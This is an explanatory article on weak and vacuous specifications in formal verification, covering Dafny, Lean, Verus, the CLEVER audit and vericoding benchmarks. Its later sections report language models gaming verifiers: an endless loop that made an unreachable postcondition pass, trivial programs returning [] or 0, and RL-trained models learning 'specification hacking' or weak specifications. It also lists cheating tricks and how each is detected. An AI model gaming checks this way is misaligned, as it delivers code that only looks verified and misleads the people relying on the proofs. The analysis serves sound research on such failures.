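A bank transfer should leave all other accounts unchanged. Stating that nothing else changes is difficult, and computer scientists call this difficulty the frame problem. *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) examines it, and the OpenJML tutorial demonstrates it with two counters. The postcondition of `increment1` requires only that the first counter go up by one. A test sets both counters to zero, calls `increment1` and asserts that the second counter is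 still zero. The method never accesses the second counter, but the verifier cannot prove the assertion because it checks the caller using the method's specification, not its code.

Adding a clause for the second counter would fix the example, but the tutorial calls this approach impractical. It would require a clause for every variable visible to any caller, and the method itself may not have access to some of them. Verification languages instead have a frame clause (`assignable` in JML, `modifies` in Dafny), which lists the memory a method may write to. Everything else stays the same.

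In JML, a method without a frame clause may change everything, so a version of `Transfer` without one could empty the account of a customer not involved in the payment. Dafny has the opposite default, and a method without a `modifies` clause may not change any existing object. If a Dafny method has two `modifies` clauses, it may write to anything on either list, according to Dafny's *Specifications*. Two `assignable` clauses in JML permit writes only to what is on both lists, which may be nothing. People and models can easily get these differences wrong when translating specifications between the two languages.

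A frame clause protects only the state it omits. A Dafny method may change any object listed in its `modifies` clause, as `Transfer` does to the payer, so each listed object needs its own `ensures` clauses unless the author can shorten the list. Dafny's manual gives the example of a class with six fields and a method that increments one of them. If the method may modify the whole object, the author must specify that the other five fields are unchanged. Writing ``modifies `i`` instead lets the method change only the field `i`, which makes those five conditions unnecessary. Dafny has no such form for single array elements, so a method that should change one element needs a clause about all the others.

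A specification can legitimately leave open the final contents of an object listed in its `modifies` clause when nobody will use them. If a method uses a caller's array as scratch space, for example, callers only need to know that the method may overwrite it, and the `modifies` clause states this. Dafny also lets a method write freely to objects it has created, since no caller could have relied on their earlier state.

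Dafny's frame clauses cover only memory, so they do not prevent a method from sending a message or deleting a file through the operating system. To exclude such effects, a specification needs a record of them. In CompCert's theorem, Leroy includes the sequence of a program's system calls in its observable behavior, so compiled code that wrote an extra line to a file would not match its source.

### Programs that never finish

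Under partial correctness, a postcondition constrains only the runs that finish. Even the complete specification of a sort then has a trivial solution:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  decreases *
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
{
  b := Sort(a);
}
```

The method calls itself with the same list forever. When the verifier checks the body, it assumes that any method called there meets its specification. Here that method is `Sort` itself, so the inner call supplies the two facts that the outer call has to prove. Dafny accepts the method only because `decreases *` turns off the termination check.

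A language model has used an endless loop in this way. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) describes a Verus function that takes a list and returns, for each position, the largest number so far. The specification was exact, and the code that computed the answer looks right, but it lacked the loop invariants, the intermediate facts that Verus needed for the proof. The model inserted `loop { assert(true); }` just before the return. Verus checks the postcondition where the function returns, and no run could reach that point, so Verus accepted a function that never returns. Verus has since started requiring a `decreases` clause on every loop.

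A `decreases` clause names a quantity that shrinks on each pass through a loop and cannot shrink forever. In Hoare's division program, the remainder shrinks on each pass only if the divisor is positive, so Toccata's version adds that precondition and names the remainder in its `decreases` clause. Manna and Pnueli extended Hoare's rules to cover termination in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (1973), which gives a method for proving correctness and termination together.

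Hoare saw a case for leaving some failures to finish out of the proof. A program may stop early because a number grows too large or because it exceeds the operating system's time limit, and ruling this out would require facts about the size and speed of a particular computer. In his 1969 paper, Hoare recommends proving that loops end, but otherwise suggests proving partial correctness and relying on the system to give a warning when it abandons a run. The omission is tolerable because of this warning, which an endless loop would not produce.

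Sometimes a program's author cannot prove that it terminates. Jourdan and colleagues did not know which conditions on a parser's table would guarantee that the interpreter stops, so they gave the interpreter "fuel", a number that falls by one at each step. When the number reaches zero, the interpreter stops and returns "out of fuel". This guarantees termination but adds another error result, and their theorem about accepted text does not limit how often that result occurs.

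A web server or an operating system should run until someone stops it, so its specification shouldn't require termination. A postcondition is of little use for such a program because it describes a state that the program should never reach. The specification has to constrain what the program does while it runs. Leroy's definition of behavior allows for this by including programs that run forever, along with the system calls they make. A compiler that satisfies CompCert's theorem may therefore produce machine code that runs forever from a server that does, but not from a program that finishes.

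## Clauses that look complete but exclude little

Most of the weak postconditions described so far need another clause. Others have a clause on the right subject, often one that mentions both the input and the output, but its logic allows wrong outputs. These gaps are harder to notice because nothing seems to be missing.

### A deduplicating sort that accepts the empty list

*CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark of 161 programming tasks with Lean specifications, adapted from a set of Python exercises called HumanEval. One task is to sort a list of integers and remove duplicates. For the input [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123], its test expects [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]. Bursuc and colleagues included the task in their vericoding benchmark as LC0033. Its postcondition, which a person wrote, has two clauses:

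```
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1) ∧
List.Sorted Int.le result
```

`l` is the input, `∀ x` means "for every x", and `result.count x` is the number of times x occurs in the result. Lean groups `∧` ("and") before `↔` ("if and only if"), so the first clause means that x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. The second clause requires ascending order. Together the clauses seem to cover membership, duplicates and order, and the first uses the "if and only if" that the draft specification for rotated arrays lacked.

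The empty list satisfies both clauses. For the first clause, take any x:

1. The left side, `x ∈ []`, is false.
2. The count of x in the empty list is 0, so `result.count x = 1` is false.
3. The right side is therefore false, whether or not x is in the input.
4. An "if and only if" is true when its two sides agree, and here both are false.

The ordering clause accepts the empty list too, as it did for the plain sort.

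Splitting the first clause into two implications shows what else it allows. The left-to-right half requires every value in the result to come from the input and to occur only once. The right-to-left half should force the program to include every value from the input:

```
x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1 → x ∈ result
```

But a value that occurs once in the result is already in the result, so this half is true whatever the program returns. The program can return any selection of the input's distinct values, in order. Both sides of the `↔` are true for each selected value and false for every other value. An input with d distinct values has $2^d$ such selections. The test list has six distinct values, so the postcondition allows 64 outputs, including [9] and [0, 123], although its author wanted only one.

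Some obvious repairs don't work. The table shows which ascending lists satisfy each version of the first clause when the input is [2, 1, 1].

| Condition for every x | Ascending lists allowed for [2, 1, 1] |
|---|---|
| `x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1` | [], [1], [2], [1, 2] |
| `x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ l.count x = 1` | [2], [2, 2], [2, 2, 2], … |
| `(x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l) ∧ result.count x = 1` | none |
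| `x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l` | [1, 2], [1, 1, 2], [1, 2, 2], … |

Counting in the input instead of the result gives the other reading of "remove duplicates", which drops every value that occurs more than once. Moving the parentheses requires every integer to occur once in the result, which no finite list can satisfy. Deleting the count leaves the right set of values but allows repeats. A strict ordering excludes the repeats:

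```
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l) ∧ List.Sorted Int.lt result
```

This version allows only [1, 2].

A specification could also define the result with Lean's own functions for sorting and removing duplicates. *CLEVER* avoids such definitions because a model could copy the algorithm from them. Its specifications are logical statements that Lean cannot evaluate, so an author can't run the postcondition on a few outputs, such as the empty list, to see which pass.

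Bursuc and colleagues report that a language model answered LC0033 with a program that always returns `[]`, and that the proof checker accepted it. Lean's automatic simplifier alone proved the first clause. The model had no description of the task in words, and the published file contains the test only as a comment, which Lean ignores. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), an audit of CLEVER, also traces the fault to the count inside the `↔`.

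### Empty ranges and missing parentheses

A "for all" statement is true when its range is empty. If it ranges over the elements of the output, a program can satisfy it by returning an empty output. One CLEVER specification puts its membership requirement inside a "for all" statement over the keys of the result. Sosso and colleagues note that a result with no keys therefore satisfies the requirement.

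An author can create the same gap while fixing an error message. Suppose a Dafny method should double every element of `a` and return the new list as `b`:

```
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> b[i] == 2 * a[i]
```

Dafny rejects this clause because `b` could be shorter than `a`, and `b[i]` would then be out of range. A tempting fix is to add a condition to the left side:

```
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| && i < |b| ==> b[i] == 2 * a[i]
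```

The error disappears, but the clause no longer constrains the length. For the input [3, 5], it accepts [], [6] and [6, 10, 7] as well as [6, 10]. The better fix is to put `ensures |b| == |a|` before the original clause, which keeps `b[i]` in range and requires the program to return an element for every position.

Missing parentheses can remove a requirement entirely. Suppose a specification should impose condition A when the input's length n is zero and condition B when it is positive:

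```
(n = 0 → A) ∧ (n > 0 → B)
```

Without the parentheses, Lean reads the formula as `n = 0 → ((A ∧ n > 0) → B)`. If n is positive, the outer implication is true because its left side is false. If n is zero, the inner implication is true because `n > 0` is false. The formula is therefore true for every input and result, whatever A and B are. Sosso and colleagues found CLEVER specifications that are always true because parentheses are missing.

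### Preconditions that no input satisfies

A precondition can exclude every input without containing `false` or an obvious contradiction. Suppose a search method needs a non-empty list in strictly ascending order:

```
requires 0 < |a|
requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |a| && 0 <= j < |a| ==> a[i] < a[j]
```

The author forgot to require that i come before j. When i and j are both 0, the second clause requires `a[0] < a[0]`, which is false for any number. No list satisfies both clauses, so Dafny would accept any body, including one that always reports "not found".

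Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, a framework for evaluating specifications that language models write, test for this by asking Verus to prove that the precondition is always false. The same test in Dafny is a lemma, a statement for Dafny to prove:

```
lemma NoValidInput(a: seq<int>)
  requires 0 < |a|
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |a| && 0 <= j < |a| ==> a[i] < a[j]
  ensures false
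{
  assert a[0] < a[0];
}
```

If Dafny accepts the lemma, no valid input exists. Without the `assert` line, Dafny may not find the contradiction, so Wang and colleagues count a precondition as false only when the proof succeeds.

The test also misses preconditions that are nearly impossible to satisfy. Deleting `0 < |a|` makes the empty list a valid input, so the verifier can no longer prove `false`. The precondition still excludes every nonempty list, and a method that always reports "not found" is correct for the empty one. Verifying code that calls the method with a nonempty list would expose the mistake.

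A postcondition that no output can satisfy usually reveals itself, since no program that finishes can meet it. It can still cause trouble when someone compares two specifications. CLEVER scores a specification from a model by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to the reference specification, the one the benchmark supplies as the right answer. If P and Q are the two specifications, the theorem to prove is:

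$$\forall f.\; (\forall x.\; P(f, x)) \leftrightarrow (\forall x.\; Q(f, x))$$

The theorem means that a program f satisfies P on every input exactly when it satisfies Q on every input. If each specification has even one input for which no output is acceptable, no program satisfies either specification on every input. Both sides are then false for every f, so the theorem holds even if P and Q describe different tasks. The two sides agree for the same reason on the empty list in LC0033.

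Sosso and colleagues found two such proofs by Claude. They suggest comparing the specifications separately for each input, so that an impossible input no longer hides disagreements about other inputs. Alternatively, they suggest requiring a program that provably satisfies each specification.

### Named predicates with trivial bodies

Authors often give a complicated condition a name and define it elsewhere. The clause `ensures IsShortestPath(route, map)` looks like a full specification of a route planner, but its strength depends on the definition:

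```
predicate IsShortestPath(route: Route, map: Map)
{
  true
}
```

With this body, the clause is equivalent to `ensures true`. Without a body, Dafny would have no definition of the predicate and could not prove that a route satisfies it, so it would report an error. Writing `true` as a placeholder removes that error.

Bursuc and colleagues show how such placeholders can arise in translation. In one Dafny task, a predicate called `ValidInput` lists several conditions on a text that describes a grid. It relies on functions that the specification does not define, which split the text into lines and words. A language model translating the task into Verus invented definitions for them. Its line-splitting function returns the single line "dummy" for any text, and the body of its `valid_input` is `true`.

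Replacing `ValidInput` with `true` makes the task harder, because the program must then handle every input. The invented functions, however, could weaken a postcondition. A clause that uses the line-splitting function to read the input would compare the output with the word "dummy" instead of the actual text.

Another of their examples specifies convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers by multiplying and adding their elements. The Lean file names a function for the sum, but its definition is blank, and the postcondition doesn't use it. The postcondition requires only that the output's length equal the sum of the two input lengths minus one. For lists of lengths 3 and 4, an output of six zeros would satisfy it.

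*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes an automatic check that flags Dafny methods whose `ensures` clauses refer to no predicate or function from the specification. Because the check is based on names rather than meanings, it would accept the `IsShortestPath` clause. The paper acknowledges that the check misses predicates that are too easy to satisfy.

### Vacuity in hardware model checking

Hardware engineers have studied statements that are true for the wrong reason since the 1990s. A model checker is a tool that determines whether a property holds for every possible run of a design, such as a circuit. A typical property is that every request eventually receives a grant:

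```
G (request → F grant)
```

`G` means "at every moment" and `F` means "now or at some later moment". A design that never makes a request satisfies the property because the left side of the implication is never true. Engineers call this antecedent failure.

More generally, a property holds vacuously if it holds and some part of it does not affect the result. To test a part, an engineer can replace it with "true", then with "false", and run the model checker on both versions. If the verdict is the same, that part makes no difference. Here are the results for three designs:

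| Property | One request, one grant, then idle | No requests or grants | Occasional requests, and a grant every second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | holds | holds | holds |
| `request` replaced with true | fails | fails | holds |
| `request` replaced with false | holds | holds | holds |
| `grant` replaced with true | holds | holds | holds |
| `grant` replaced with false | fails | holds | fails |

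In the first design, both `request` and `grant` matter. In the second, `grant` makes no difference because there are no requests. In the third, `request` makes no difference because grants keep coming anyway.

Two of the replacements always hold, so the engineer only needs to check the other two. Replacing `request` with "true" gives the property that grants keep occurring forever, and replacing `grant` with "false" gives the property that no request ever occurs. Both are stronger than the original. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. They credit Beer and colleagues at IBM with an efficient algorithm, published in 1997, for a restricted set of properties. Kupferman and Vardi later extended the method to more expressive languages and examined formulas in finer detail.

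A vacuous result does not always indicate a mistake. The second design may have a disconnected request line, while the third may simply issue more grants than it needs to. *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* (Ben-David and Kupferman) notes that users find many vacuity reports highly informative and others meaningless.

The same replacement test partly exposes the fault in LC0033. For a program that always returns the empty list, the first clause holds whether `x ∈ l` is replaced with "true" or "false", so the input has no effect on the verdict. For a correct program, replacing `x ∈ l` with "false" makes the clause fail, because the clause would then require an empty result. Replacing the count condition with "false" has the same effect. The test therefore detects no fault when the program is correct, even though the postcondition is just as weak.

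Finding the fault without a trivial program requires testing the specification alone. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* addresses this problem for temporal formulas like the one above, and notes that it is unclear how to define vacuity when there is no system to check. Wang and colleagues adapt vacuity detection to Verus by testing for preconditions that are always false and postconditions that are true for every input and output. The postcondition test ignores the precondition, so a contradictory precondition cannot make a sound postcondition look trivial.

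LC0033 would pass both tests, because it accepts every list as input and its postcondition rejects some outputs, such as [2, 1]. Testing each half of the `↔` separately would reveal the fault, since the right-to-left half is true for every input and output.

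## What code-writing models do with a weak postcondition

A program that sorted its input and removed duplicates would also have satisfied LC0033, but the model that returned the empty list had an easier proof to write. A model that can submit any program that verifies, and can try again after each failure, tends towards programs that are easy to prove, and under a weak postcondition the easiest may be trivial.

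### How retries select for easy proofs

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing proofs, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. But the process ends at the first valid proof, and some programs are much easier to prove correct than others. If a sorting specification requires only ordered output, Dafny can verify without any help a method that returns the empty list. To verify an insertion sort, it needs loop invariants about which parts of the list are already in order, and it rejects a working sort if they are missing or too weak. Bursuc and colleagues found that models write implementations easily but struggle with the proofs, and that longer solutions fail more often.

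Suppose, as a made-up example, that one attempt in ten is a trivial program, which always verifies, and the rest are real attempts, which verify 20% of the time. After one attempt, the verifier has accepted a trivial program for 10% of tasks and a real one for 18%. With up to five independent attempts, stopping at the first accepted program, those shares rise to 29% and 52%. In both cases, trivial programs make up just over a third of the accepted programs, although they are a tenth of the attempts.

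Real attempts depend on earlier ones, because the model receives the error message from the previous attempt. It can then repair the proof or simplify the program until there is little left to prove.

The same pressure does less harm when the postcondition is complete. An incorrect program cannot pass verification, so the model tends to write the simplest correct one, such as an insertion sort instead of a faster but more complicated algorithm.

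### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues published their benchmark of 12,504 specifications in three languages in September 2025. They wrote some themselves, derived others from programming exercises, library documentation and earlier benchmarks, and used language models to translate many between languages. Removing tasks that did not compile or failed quality checks left 10,868 for their experiments.

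A model received each specification and the definitions that specification relied on, but no unit tests and no description of the task in words. After a failed attempt, it received the error message and could try again, up to four times for most tasks and nine times for BigNum, a set of arithmetic tasks based on cryptographic software. Between attempts, the model could change its program to make the proof easier.

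| Language | Specifications | Tasks after checks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 2,166 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

The Lean success rates leave out 4,006 tasks from a source called FVAPPS, which Bursuc and colleagues reported separately.

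Bursuc and colleagues used two main defenses against cheating. A script searched each answer for statements that make the verifier skip a proof, such as `assume false` in Dafny or `sorry` in Lean. The models could also fill in only marked gaps in a file, so they could not replace a postcondition in the surrounding specification with `ensures true`. The researchers had expected a subtler trick, where a model opens a comment in one gap and closes it in another so that the verifier ignores the specification in between, but no model tried it.

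Neither defense affects a program that legitimately satisfies a weak postcondition. To look for other problems, Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% of the sampled specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. Most of the weak Verus specifications became weak in translation, while some of the weak Lean ones were already weak in the source.

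These percentages are rough. The sample contained at most 125 programs, so 9% is about 11 specifications, and each source contributed up to five programs regardless of its size. The sample also included only solved tasks. If weak specifications are easier to satisfy, they make up a larger share of solved tasks than of the whole benchmark. The 9% counts weak specifications rather than trivial programs, since a model can write the intended program even when the specification doesn't require it.

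Bursuc and colleagues separated the FVAPPS results because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 was the only one of nine models to do better on FVAPPS than on the Lean tasks from APPS, a collection of programming exercises from which FVAPPS also derives. It solved 38.0% of the FVAPPS tasks and 18.4% of the APPS tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 4.0% and 24.0%. Weak specifications may have helped GPT-5, but the two sets differ in other ways too. Some FVAPPS tasks require several functions that work together, while the other set comes from a part of APPS with generally harder exercises. The success rates therefore can't show how many solutions were trivial. FVAPPS includes unit tests that could have helped to answer this, but Bursuc and colleagues did not run them in these experiments.

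Newer systems have higher success rates. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training open models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters on feedback from a verifier. On held-out tasks, success at generating verified code rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, and from 56.3% to 100% on a benchmark called SWE-Proof. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) raised a model's success rate on a small set of Lean vericoding tasks from 46.2% to 69.2% without further training, mainly by splitting proofs into smaller goals. The task sets differ, so these rates are not directly comparable with the 2025 results. A trivial program that satisfies a weak postcondition also counts as a success in these rates.

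### Correct answers or specification gaming

Bursuc and colleagues write that models were "correctly giving trivial solutions when the specs were weak". They consider a weak specification a valid task, though not the one its author intended. However, their caption for LC0033 describes the model as exploiting an incomplete specification. Tan, a co-author of the benchmark, calls the same behavior "specification hacking". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses an older definition of reward hacking from Amodei and colleagues, in which an agent exploits loopholes in an objective instead of doing the intended task. Writing a trivial program fits that definition even if the model broke no rule.

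Much of the disagreement depends on what information the model had about the task. In the vericoding experiments, it had almost nothing besides the specification, and a sparse postcondition could have been deliberate. The Dafny prompt included the instruction "Implement real logic!", but this came right after a ban on assumed proofs and did not describe the program's purpose. In Tan's training experiments, the prompt also described the task in words, and the model still learned to return constants. That answer is harder to call correct, although the training did not reward following the description.

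The label also affects who is expected to fix the problem. If trivial solutions count as correct, the specification's author has to fix it. If they count as gaming, developers can also try to train models to report mismatches between the description and the postcondition.

Under either name, a trivial program differs from three other ways to get a false success.

| What the model does | Example | What can detect it |
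|---|---|---|
| disables the proof | adds `assume false` | a search for forbidden statements |
| changes the specification | replaces `ensures sorted(a)` with `ensures true`, or adds `requires a.Length == 0` | a comparison with the original clauses |
| exploits a fault in the checking software | prints the text that a faulty checker accepts as evidence of success | tests of the checker |
| writes a trivial program | returns 0 when the postcondition is `result >= 0` | an examination of the specification or the program's behavior |

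For the third problem, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* proposes testing the checker on many generated answers before training begins.

Tan's measure of cheating can miss trivial programs that satisfy a weak postcondition. Tan defines a "strict success" as a program that verifies, leaves the specification unchanged and contains no forbidden statements. The "hack rate" is the share of verified programs that are not strict successes. A method that returns 0 under `ensures result >= 0` is a strict success, so it does not add to the hack rate, even though it is Tan's own example of specification hacking. The audit in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* can also miss trivial programs, because it rejects answers that change the specification or assume what they should prove, and trivial programs do neither.

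### Training with a verifier as the reward

Retries select among the programs a model already tends to write. Reinforcement learning changes those tendencies by making rewarded programs more likely.

Tan used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several answers to the same task and compares their rewards. Each answer receives a score called its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

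Here r<sub>i</sub> is the answer's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In Tan's first experiment, a program earned a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify. Suppose one of eight answers returns a constant and verifies, while the other seven are real attempts that compile but lack a loop invariant. The mean reward is about 0.21. The constant answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each real attempt gets about −0.4. Training makes the constant answer more likely and the real attempts less likely, even if some of them needed only one more line.

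Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 618 Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark that were derived from APPS. Answers that changed the specification or disabled the verifier received zero reward. On 265 other tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

To find out why, Tan examined answers that the training software had recorded at regular intervals for five tasks. The answers became short and repetitive. In the Cowbell Packing task, the only postcondition was `ensures result >= 0`, and the model satisfied it with `result := 0`.

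Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification defined a function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that computed the answer as `a * b - a - b + 1`. The postcondition required the result to equal the value of this function, so the model called it. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, but the postcondition isn't weak, because it allows only one result for each input. The program gives the required answer, but the task no longer tests whether a model can work out the formula. Bursuc and colleagues reduced this problem by marking some functions as "ghost", so that specifications can use them but compiled code cannot.

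Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the increase each fault caused, but they show that the reward rose partly for reasons other than better programming.

Tan addressed the problem by removing bad tasks before training. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every Dafny task in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it revealed. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS. It removed easy tasks and revealing specifications as well as unfaithful ones, so the number removed can't be used to estimate how many specifications were weak.

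Training on the remaining tasks was much harder. The average reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. One reason is that the method learns only from differences within a group. If each answer verifies with probability p, and only verification earns a reward, a group of K answers contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

For groups of eight, this is 99% when p is 50% but 8% when p is 1%. Removing tasks with trivial solutions made the reward a better measure of programming but also made it rarer.

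Tan then trained a larger model that could make up to four attempts at each task, using Dafny's error messages. The penalty for cheating was now 0.5. The model solved 5.4% of held-out tasks before training and 31.1% afterwards. Tan cautions that the improvement over the earlier experiment may not come from the retries, because the model, the reward and the training software all changed too.

The recorded attempts also show that a model can respond to failure by simplifying its program. The first attempt failed in 558 of the 800 training episodes that Tan examined, and in 293 of those, the model later submitted an empty or nearly empty program. In one case, it first wrote a real loop whose invariant Dafny could not prove, then made three nearly empty attempts. All three failed, but one might have passed if the postcondition had been weak enough.

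The same problem can occur when the model writes the specification instead of the program. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a model trained to write Dafny specifications for existing code. It earned rewards when a specification compiled and when the verifier could prove that the code met it. The model learned to write weak specifications that almost any code would meet.

*SpecRL* (2026) explains why a model can get stuck writing weak specifications. An informative specification that fails to verify gets a lower reward than an empty one that verifies, so small steps towards better specifications lower the reward. Its training method therefore gives no reward for vacuous clauses such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, for `assume` statements or for changes to the code. These rules still permit weak clauses such as `result >= 0`, so *SpecRL* also uses tests to reward specifications for completeness.

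### Proofs about existing code

A weak postcondition carries less risk when the program already exists and the model supplies only the proof. A model asked to verify a working sort, for example, can't replace it with code that returns an empty list. Bursuc and colleagues also tested this kind of task on the 782 programs in the original DafnyBench. Claude Opus 4.1 verified 89% of them, up from 68% for the best model in June 2024. Some of these programs may also have weak specifications, but adding a proof doesn't change what they do.

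Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project of this kind, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small programs that developers already used to test the libraries with random inputs. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

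As a complete specification of a library, this would be extremely weak, because a program that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy it. But the libraries already parsed files or decoded images before anyone wrote a proof, and still do. Users can judge that main function from experience and existing tests, and the property adds to what they know.

Repairs are an exception, because a repair is new code. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found hundreds of errors during the project and prepared fixes for them. A fix that made a library reject every difficult file could satisfy the no-crash property while breaking the library for its users. The library's ordinary tests would have to catch this.

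Readers can also mistake a narrow property for a broad one. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) recommends replacing the phrase "formally verified software" with a statement of the properties proved and the program they were proved about. Keles argues that when verification took experts years, readers could assume the properties were not trivial, because the experts' reputations depended on the work. AI has produced too many proofs for that assumption to be safe.

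The Anthropic project also included tasks with more demanding specifications. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation conforms to the format's published standard. The project also generated a new interpreter for part of the Python language, written in Rust, and checked it with Verus. Requiring only that the program never crash would be a poor specification for a new interpreter, because a program that accepted any Python code and did nothing would satisfy it.

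## Weak postconditions in specifications that experts had reviewed

Experts who set out to write a complete specification can still produce one that a trivial program satisfies. The most detailed evidence comes from *CLEVER*, the Lean benchmark that contains the deduplicating sort. People wrote its 161 reference specifications by hand, and the benchmark appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Sosso and colleagues then audited all 161 and found 80 arguably erroneous. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings one by one and accepted them all.

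### How the audit worked

Sosso and colleagues used three AI systems, built on the language models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. For each task, a system read the natural-language description and wrote its own Lean specification without seeing the reference specification. It then tried to prove the two specifications equivalent. If they differed, it had to argue, typically with a concrete counterexample, that the reference was wrong, that its own specification was wrong, or that both were defensible readings of the description.

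Claude gave the final verdicts, going through the tasks up to three times with different instructions. For 65 tasks, it proved at least one of its specifications equivalent to the reference. It judged 80 references erroneous and 13 others defensible but different from its own reading. In one more task, a function that the benchmark supplied was at fault, and for the last two, Claude produced no valid specification.

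The other two models were not used to reach these verdicts, so their results are a useful check. At least one of them flagged the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 tasks with a faulty reference or function, and in only 8 of the other 80. Five of those 8 were among the 13 tasks with two defensible readings. The three systems were not fully independent, because they used the same prompts and Lean tools, but the benchmark's creators had no obvious reason to accept false criticism of their own work.

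The audit would also have missed any mistake that every model shared with the reference. In three cases, a model made the same mistake as the reference and the proof of equivalence succeeded, but other attempts exposed the mistake.

Some verdicts depend on how much looseness counts as deliberate. In two filtering tasks, the reference allows the output in any order, while the models' specifications required it to keep the input's order. Sosso and colleagues consider both readings defensible. But they count as an error a reference for swapping the case of letters that, like the `changeCase` specification, does not require the output to be the same letter as the input. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they call this reading uncommon but defensible.

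### Slips in translating conditions into Lean

In 48 of the 80 references, the author made a slip in expressing a condition in Lean. In 34, the author misunderstood the task or omitted part of it. Two references have both problems.

The most common slip, in 15 references, is to confuse "P and Q" with "if P then Q". Suppose a program should compute the remainder of 2ⁿ divided by p, which makes sense only if p is positive. Compare these two postconditions:

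```
0 < p ∧ result = 2 ^ n % p
0 < p → result = 2 ^ n % p
```

With the arrow, the program may return anything when p is 0. With `∧`, the postcondition is false when p is 0, whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it for every input. One CLEVER reference uses `∧` to require a positive modulus.

The opposite confusion makes a postcondition weak. In another task, the result should be a string of binary digits, but the reference puts that requirement on the left of an implication. If a program returns other characters, the left side is false and the rest of the condition no longer applies.

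Missing parentheses account for 12 references. Here is a simplified specification for finding the length of a string `s`, where `LengthIsRight` stands for the full condition on the length:

```
result = 0 ↔ s.isEmpty ∧ LengthIsRight s result
```

The author meant to write `(result = 0 ↔ s.isEmpty) ∧ LengthIsRight s result`. Because Lean groups `∧` before `↔`, a program that always returns 7 satisfies the version without parentheses:

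1. The left side, `7 = 0`, is always false.
2. If the string is not empty, `s.isEmpty` is false, which makes the right side false.
3. If the string is empty, `LengthIsRight` is false because 7 is not its length, so the right side is false again.
4. The two sides therefore agree for every string.

Joining two cases with "or" can be just as damaging. If a program should meet condition P when A is true and condition Q when A is false, the specification needs both `A → P` and `¬A → Q`. One reference specification instead has the form `(A → P) ∨ (¬A → Q)`. Either A or its negation must be false, so one of the implications is always true, and the program never has to meet P or Q.

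Lean's conventions caused smaller groups of errors. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. One way to look up a list element returns a default value when the position is out of range. In one reference, this default lets a program add elements that are not in the input. In another, the default character is "A", which counts as a vowel, so no vowel count for the empty string can satisfy the specification.

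### How many of the errors weaken a specification

The same type of error can make a specification either too weak or impossible to satisfy. The audit's appendix describes each fault in one line, which is usually enough to tell which effect it had. The counts of weak references below are based on these descriptions, so they are approximate.

| Error | References | Weak, approximately | What a weak one allows |
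|---|---|---|---|
| "and" confused with "if … then" | 15 | 5 | always returning "YES" |
| missing parentheses | 12 | 8 | always returning −1 |
| "for all" over values for which the condition makes no sense | 7 | 2 | returning an empty output |
| natural-number subtraction or division | 4 | 2 | a running count that goes down |
| default value for a position out of range | 4 | 1 | elements that are not in the input |
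| mismatched number types | 3 | 0 | |
| "or" that is too easy to satisfy | 3 | 3 | a list of the wrong length |
| "there exists" that is too easy to satisfy | 2 | 2 | the empty list, in the deduplicating sort |
| wrong meaning | 21 | 3 | a "second-smallest" number that is not in the list |
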